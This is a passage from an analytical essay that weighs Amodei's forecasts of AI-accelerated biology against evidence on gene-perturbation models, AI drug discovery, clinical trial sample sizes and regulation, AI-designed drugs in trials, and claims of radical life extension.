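A model that could predict how a cell reacts to a change would let biologists skip many experiments. McCarty calls this goal a "virtual cell" and thinks it will require much more experimental data. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested how close models had come to this goal.

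One study used data from human leukaemia cells in which researchers had turned up the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. Seven deep-learning models learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted how gene activity would change for the other 62 pairs. A simpler method added together the effects of the two single genes. If one gene doubled the activity of a third and the other left it unchanged, this method predicted a doubling. None of the seven models made better predictions than the simpler method.

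In another part of the study, models gained little from prior training on large collections of undisturbed cells, but more from data on cells whose genes researchers had altered. This supports the critics, because someone has to run experiments to get that data. However, the study covered specialised models from before 2026, not a general AI system that can choose its own experiments.

Prediction can work when researchers collect data for that purpose. Cultivarium, a non-profit that McCarty describes, gathers data on how microbes grow. Its model was 92% accurate at predicting whether a microbe tolerates oxygen and 73% accurate at predicting the temperature at which it grows best. The model could also make predictions for microbes that nobody had grown.

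### What drug companies have found

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, is much more dismissive. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 drug compounds, and that none had independently produced a working drug. Ramesh reports that Leiden called the idea of AI curing 90% of human diseases within seven years "complete BS".

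Fifty failures are a reason for buyers of AI drug software to be cautious. But Leiden did not describe how Vertex defined a working drug, how long the companies had or how well human chemists did with the same compounds, and a fair comparison would need all three. Producing a drug independently is also a demanding standard, since most AI companies work with laboratory scientists. The test is weak evidence of what powerful AI could do.

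Anthropic's own drug programmes, some of them for forms of muscular dystrophy, do not yet provide evidence for either side. Most were still preclinical in October 2026, but Anthropic had formed its biology group only that spring, so they would probably be at this stage even if Amodei were right.

### How to settle the dispute

Researchers could directly measure what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence by giving an AI-led team and a human-led team the same laboratory, budget and open problem, such as finding out what 50 unexplained *E. coli* genes do. If the AI-led team explained several times as many genes in a year, intelligence would have been the limiting factor. If the teams did about equally well, AI could still speed up biology by running more experiments, but somebody would have to pay for them. The binder results come closest to this test because they compare success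 rates per design, but they cover only one early step in making a drug.

McCarty's plant-gene question would make a good test of prediction. An AI system could predict which of 1,000 plant genes will produce working proteins in *E. coli*, and a laboratory could then test them all. He says a human gene costs several hundred dollars. If plant genes cost about the same, the DNA would cost less than $1 million. A model that got nearly all of the predictions right would have made that kind of experiment unnecessary. The same test in human cells would be more relevant to medicine, and a system that passed it for cell types missing from its training data would answer much of McCarty's objection.

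## Whether trials in people and research on ageing can be shortened

A drug still has to be tested in people, however well an AI system designs it. Amodei's forecast allows about a year for this testing, but he later put the current time at seven or eight years.

### Amodei's case for one-year trials

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei complains about the bureaucracy of clinical trials, but he thinks they are slow in large part because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects. Researchers need huge studies to tell such a small benefit from chance, and regulators then have to weigh it against the harm. A drug that works very well gets through trials and review faster because its effect is obvious.

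Amodei concludes that "~1 year end-to-end for a drug" is feasible. That would be fast enough to transform medicine in 5 to 10 years if laboratories develop many drugs in parallel and each disease needs only "a few tries". He also hopes AI will produce better animal and cell models, or even simulations, so that fewer drugs fail in people.

Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which he says received approval in nine months. Moderna's vaccine took about that long to go from its first volunteer in March 2020 to an emergency use authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in December. This authorisation is temporary and requires less follow-up than full approval. Full approval came in August 2021 for the Pfizer vaccine and in January 2022 for Moderna's, roughly 16 and 22 months after their first human tests.

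The circumstances were also unusual. Developers overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and manufactured doses before they had the results. The virus was spreading so fast that a trial could collect enough infections within months. Even so, Pfizer's trial needed about 44,000 people to produce 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 of them in the placebo group. The vaccine worked extremely well, but the trial had to be large because few participants caught the disease.

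Amodei thinks the COVID vaccines "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months". According to Asterisk's *From warp speed to 100 days*, critics at the time pointed to the several weeks between the trial results and the authorisation. Removing those weeks would still have left the process well over two months long, because the large trials began in late July and reported their first results in November. Approval in two months would have required a different kind of trial, such as one in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers.

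In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". He also said that it took a year and a half to get the COVID vaccine to everyone. Patel then assumed for the sake of argument that trials take a year. Critics have since attributed the one-year figure to Amodei. It fairly represents his essay, although it was Patel who introduced it in the interview.

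### A better drug and a faster trial

Ruxandra Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its duration. Teslo co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which works to make trials easier to run. She writes that only about 10% of drugs entering trials succeed, and that most AI work in biology is meant to raise this figure. A trial's duration, even for a good drug, depends on how long it takes to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, ship fragile vials to hospitals and wait for the outcome.

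Amodei is right, however, that a stronger drug needs fewer patients. Statisticians often measure the strength of an effect by taking the difference between the average results of two groups and dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. If *d* is the answer, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect needs roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

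A trial needs about 392 people per group to detect a weak effect of 0.2, but only about 25 to detect a strong effect of 0.8. The wait for the outcome is the same in both cases. The table shows total trial time, assuming an invented recruitment rate of 50 patients a month across hospitals.

| Effect (*d*) | People per group | Time to recruit | Total if the outcome takes 3 months | Total if the outcome takes 3 years |
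|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 16 months | 19 months | 52 months |
| 0.5 | 63 | 2.5 months | 5.5 months | 38.5 months |
| 0.8 | 25 | 1 month | 4 months | 37 months |

The stronger drug makes the trial almost five times as fast if patients respond within three months, but saves less than a third of the time if the outcome takes three years.

Small trials are also likely to miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, researchers who give it to 25 people have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one case. They would have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance.

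Teslo's distinction applies to a single trial, though, and patients also have to wait through the failures. If each drug takes seven years to test and two fail, one after the other, before a third succeeds, the cure takes 21 years. If AI had found the successful drug first, the cure would have taken seven years with no change to the trials, though that is still most of Amodei's decade.

### The osteoporosis case

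Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones and mostly affects women after menopause. It has an unusually good animal model. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as these women do, and the rats' response to a drug reliably predicts the response in people. Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for all diseases.

Only two osteoporosis drug candidates remain in late-stage trials, despite this advantage, which is the kind Amodei expects AI to provide elsewhere.

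Teslo blames the endpoint, a reduction in fractures. Fractures are fairly rare even among high-risk patients, and they depend on age and falls as well as bone strength. A Phase III trial therefore typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

The case is good evidence that a high success rate does not make trials cheap, but weaker evidence about drugs far better than today's. Suppose 2% of patients on existing treatment break a bone during a three-year trial. A trial of a new drug that prevents 30% of those fractures would need about 14,600 participants by the usual formula for comparing two percentages, which is within Teslo's range. If the drug prevented 80%, the trial would need only about 1,450.

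A company with such a drug could also keep the trial large and finish it early, since 14,600 people have about as many fractures in four months as 1,450 people have in three years. The COVID vaccine trials were quick because they, too, were large. But a four-month trial would work only if the drug strengthened bones almost immediately, and it would reveal little about the safety of a drug that people take for years.

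The length of trials also affects which diseases companies choose to work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which about 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers relied on short-term surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research spending. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. If AI improves drugs while trials stay slow, Teslo expects research money to go to diseases where trials produce results quickly, and research on ageing to lag behind.

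### Surrogate endpoints and the need for human data

Teslo and Amodei agree that medicine needs more surrogate endpoints. A trial that measured bone density instead of waiting for fractures would be much shorter. AI could help find such measurements and check them against the results of past trials.

But Teslo points out that it took 12 years to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. Different companies held the trial data, nobody had much reason to pay for an endpoint that competitors could use for free, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. She says these were the obstacles, rather than the science. A more intelligent analyst would still have needed the companies to share their data.

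She also doubts that AI can predict how a drug will affect people without much more human data. Most AI systems in drug development are trained on data from animals and from cells in dishes, which are imperfect guides to human biology. Small early trials could supply better data, because researchers use them to learn how a drug behaves in the body. But better models would need more of this data, which arrives only as fast as people can run trials.

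The immunologist Derya Unutmaz is more hopeful. In FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, he suggests that a detailed enough model of a patient's biology could shorten trials from years to months or even weeks. But building such a model would first require data from real patients, so Teslo's loop would limit how soon it could be ready.

Teslo proposes making early trials easier to start. In Australia, most can go ahead once an ethics committee has approved them and the organisers have notified the regulator. In the United States, researchers typically have to apply to the FDA as well as pass an ethics review. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can begin giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones.

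### Amodei's proposals for drug approval

Amodei (June 2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, partly because the rules assume that drugs often fail and are often unsafe. He expects AI to produce many more drugs, with larger effects and fewer side effects, and thinks they will "simply jam or overload this system" unless it changes.

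He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments. His list covers:

- computer models of how a drug moves through the body and what it does there;
- predictions of toxicity, to avoid tests in several animal species;
- more accurate choice of doses, so that trials need to compare fewer of them;
- the use of large datasets to validate biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body;
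- synthetic control groups, which reduce the number of volunteers a trial has to recruit;
- surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and diseases that destroy brain cells.

He also asks for "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval" for treatments that turn out to work very well. Most items on the list would make testing smaller or cheaper. Only surrogate endpoints would directly shorten the wait for a patient's outcome, which even a more effective drug often cannot shorten.

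In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi accept part of this. They propose that every major test should have to resolve a specific uncertainty, and that regulators should accept a validated model where it can resolve that uncertainty. Their example is biosimilars, near copies of complex biological medicines, for which laboratory comparison with the original can make a further trial of effectiveness unnecessary.

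Their opposite example is an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has tested in people. They think "no algorithm's confidence can substitute for a real trial" of such a drug. People learn whether to trust an AI model by checking its predictions against the results of earlier trials, and a completely new approach has no earlier trials. This is a problem for Amodei because his most ambitious predictions depend on new treatments of this kind.

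### AI-designed drugs in human trials

AI has so far sped up drug development unevenly, and the drug rentosertib is an example. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, by blocking the protein TNIK. AI systems at Insilico Medicine picked out the protein and designed the drug. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* puts the time from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate at about 18 months. A Phase I trial then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

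The Phase IIa trial, published in June 2025, gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* says the trial's purpose was to test safety and tolerability, and reports rare liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium. The volume of air patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* treats the drug's effectiveness as unconfirmed.

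That caution is reasonable. With about 18 people in each group, the formula above gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 0.93 or more. The result is encouraging, but a drug can easily look better or worse than it is when the groups are this small.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in a Phase III trial had received the drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists about 320 patients at 47 centres in China, with the main results due in October 2029. The trial will take about three years, twice as long as it took to discover and design the drug, although each patient takes the drug for only one year. Recruitment probably takes up much of the remaining time, and better organisation could shorten it.

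No AI-designed drug had full FDA approval by December 2026. The closest candidate is Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether it counts as AI-designed is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by combining machine learning with physics simulations, and the company's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

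Zasocitinib is still a useful test of Amodei's argument, because it works well and quickly. AIAIAI.FYI reports that 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. About a dozen people in each group would probably have been enough to detect a difference that large. Takeda's Phase III results cover nearly 3,000 patients, and the FDA's decision will come about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound in 2020.

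So under present rules, the drug's trials took much longer than one year, even with a large effect and a short endpoint. Amodei could take this as an argument for his reforms, but psoriasis patients may take a pill for years, and a trial of two dozen people could not have shown whether long-term use was safe.

### The prediction of a 150-year lifespan

Trials of ageing treatments are the hardest to shorten, because the outcome takes decades to appear. Amodei nevertheless calls a doubling of life expectancy to 150 years "on trend", because it almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to 75.

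The trend is a poor guide, because life expectancy can rise without anyone living longer. If 40% of a population die at age 1 and the rest at 66, life expectancy is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 66, or 40 years. If medicine prevents all the early deaths and everyone dies at 66, life expectancy rises to 66, although the oldest people live no longer than before. Saving children can produce this gain only once. An average of 150 would require the typical person to live 28 years longer than Jeanne Calment, the longest-lived person on record, who died at 122.

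Amodei knows that the 20th century's gains in life expectancy came mostly from preventing early deaths. In a footnote, he defends looking at the trend "from a greater distance" because a smooth trend in anything complex is the sum of very different components. Many technologies do improve this way, with a new method taking over as an old one reaches its limit. But the trend continues only if there is a new method, and nobody has yet shown that a treatment can slow human ageing.

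Curing diseases one by one would not be enough. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, as Works in Progress' *The perks of being a mole rat* explains. If medicine halved the risk at every age, people would reach each level of risk eight years later, so life expectancy would rise by only about eight years. To add 75 years this way, medicine would have to cut the risk roughly 660-fold. Slowing ageing itself, so that the risk doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, would nearly double life expectancy.

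In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (*Nature Aging*, 2024), S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, unless medicine can markedly slow ageing.

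The study undermines the claim that 150 is on trend. It does not rule out the prediction, because it makes an exception for the treatment Amodei expects AI to supply.

### Rats, turtles and people

Amodei's evidence that such a treatment is possible comes from animals. He writes that existing drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% with few ill effects. The best-known results are smaller and come from mice. In tests sponsored by the US National Institute on Aging, the drug rapamycin extended the median lifespan of mice by up to about a quarter. Even if Amodei's range applied fully to people, it would raise a life expectancy of 75 to between 94 and 112.

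He also mentions turtles that live 200 years. The oldest well-documented tortoise hatched around 1832, nearly 200 years ago, and biologists have estimated ages above 200 for bowhead whales, which are mammals like us. These animals show that a large body can last that long, but not that a drug could make a human body do so.

*Extending maximal human lifespan*, a chapter on the mathematics of ageing, gives some support to both sides. In its model, the body's sources of damage multiply with age until it can't remove the damage fast enough. Between yeast and humans, evolution slowed the growth of these sources by a factor of about ten million, so the rate can change enormously. But the chapter also suggests that humans, as the longest-lived primates, may be close to their natural limit.

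Supporters of ageing research think the animal results might carry over to people. A speaker on 80,000 Hours, a careers advice site, said scientists know many ways to lengthen the lives of mice and some could plausibly work in people, but did not expect the next decade's therapies to extend life enormously. An article in National Geographic noted that none of the experimental drugs with "such dazzling effects in mice" had yet reached the market.

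Life Biosciences has launched the first clinical trial of cellular reprogramming, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*. The treatment gives cells instructions for making three proteins that switch genes on and off, to try to return the cells to a younger state. Success would be important, but the trial cannot show that people live longer.

### How anyone would know

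Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker of ageing, which would let researchers test a treatment without waiting for people to die. He adds that it must be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. For example, grey hair is a sign of age, but dyeing it does not extend anyone's life.

To prove that a biomarker avoids this problem, researchers would need to show that people live longer when a treatment improves the biomarker, which means following them for years. Bone density took 12 years to qualify even though researchers already had completed fracture trials to compare it with, and no such trials exist for ageing.

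As Amodei concedes, a doubling of the human lifespan would be hard to confirm in time, since someone who is 80 in 2036 would not turn 150 until 2106. It would be easier to check whether a treatment slows ageing. An older adult's risk of dying normally more than doubles over ten years. If that risk stayed flat in a large group of treated people while rising as usual in a comparison group, researchers would have strong evidence within the decade that the treatment slowed ageing, though not that anyone would live to 150.
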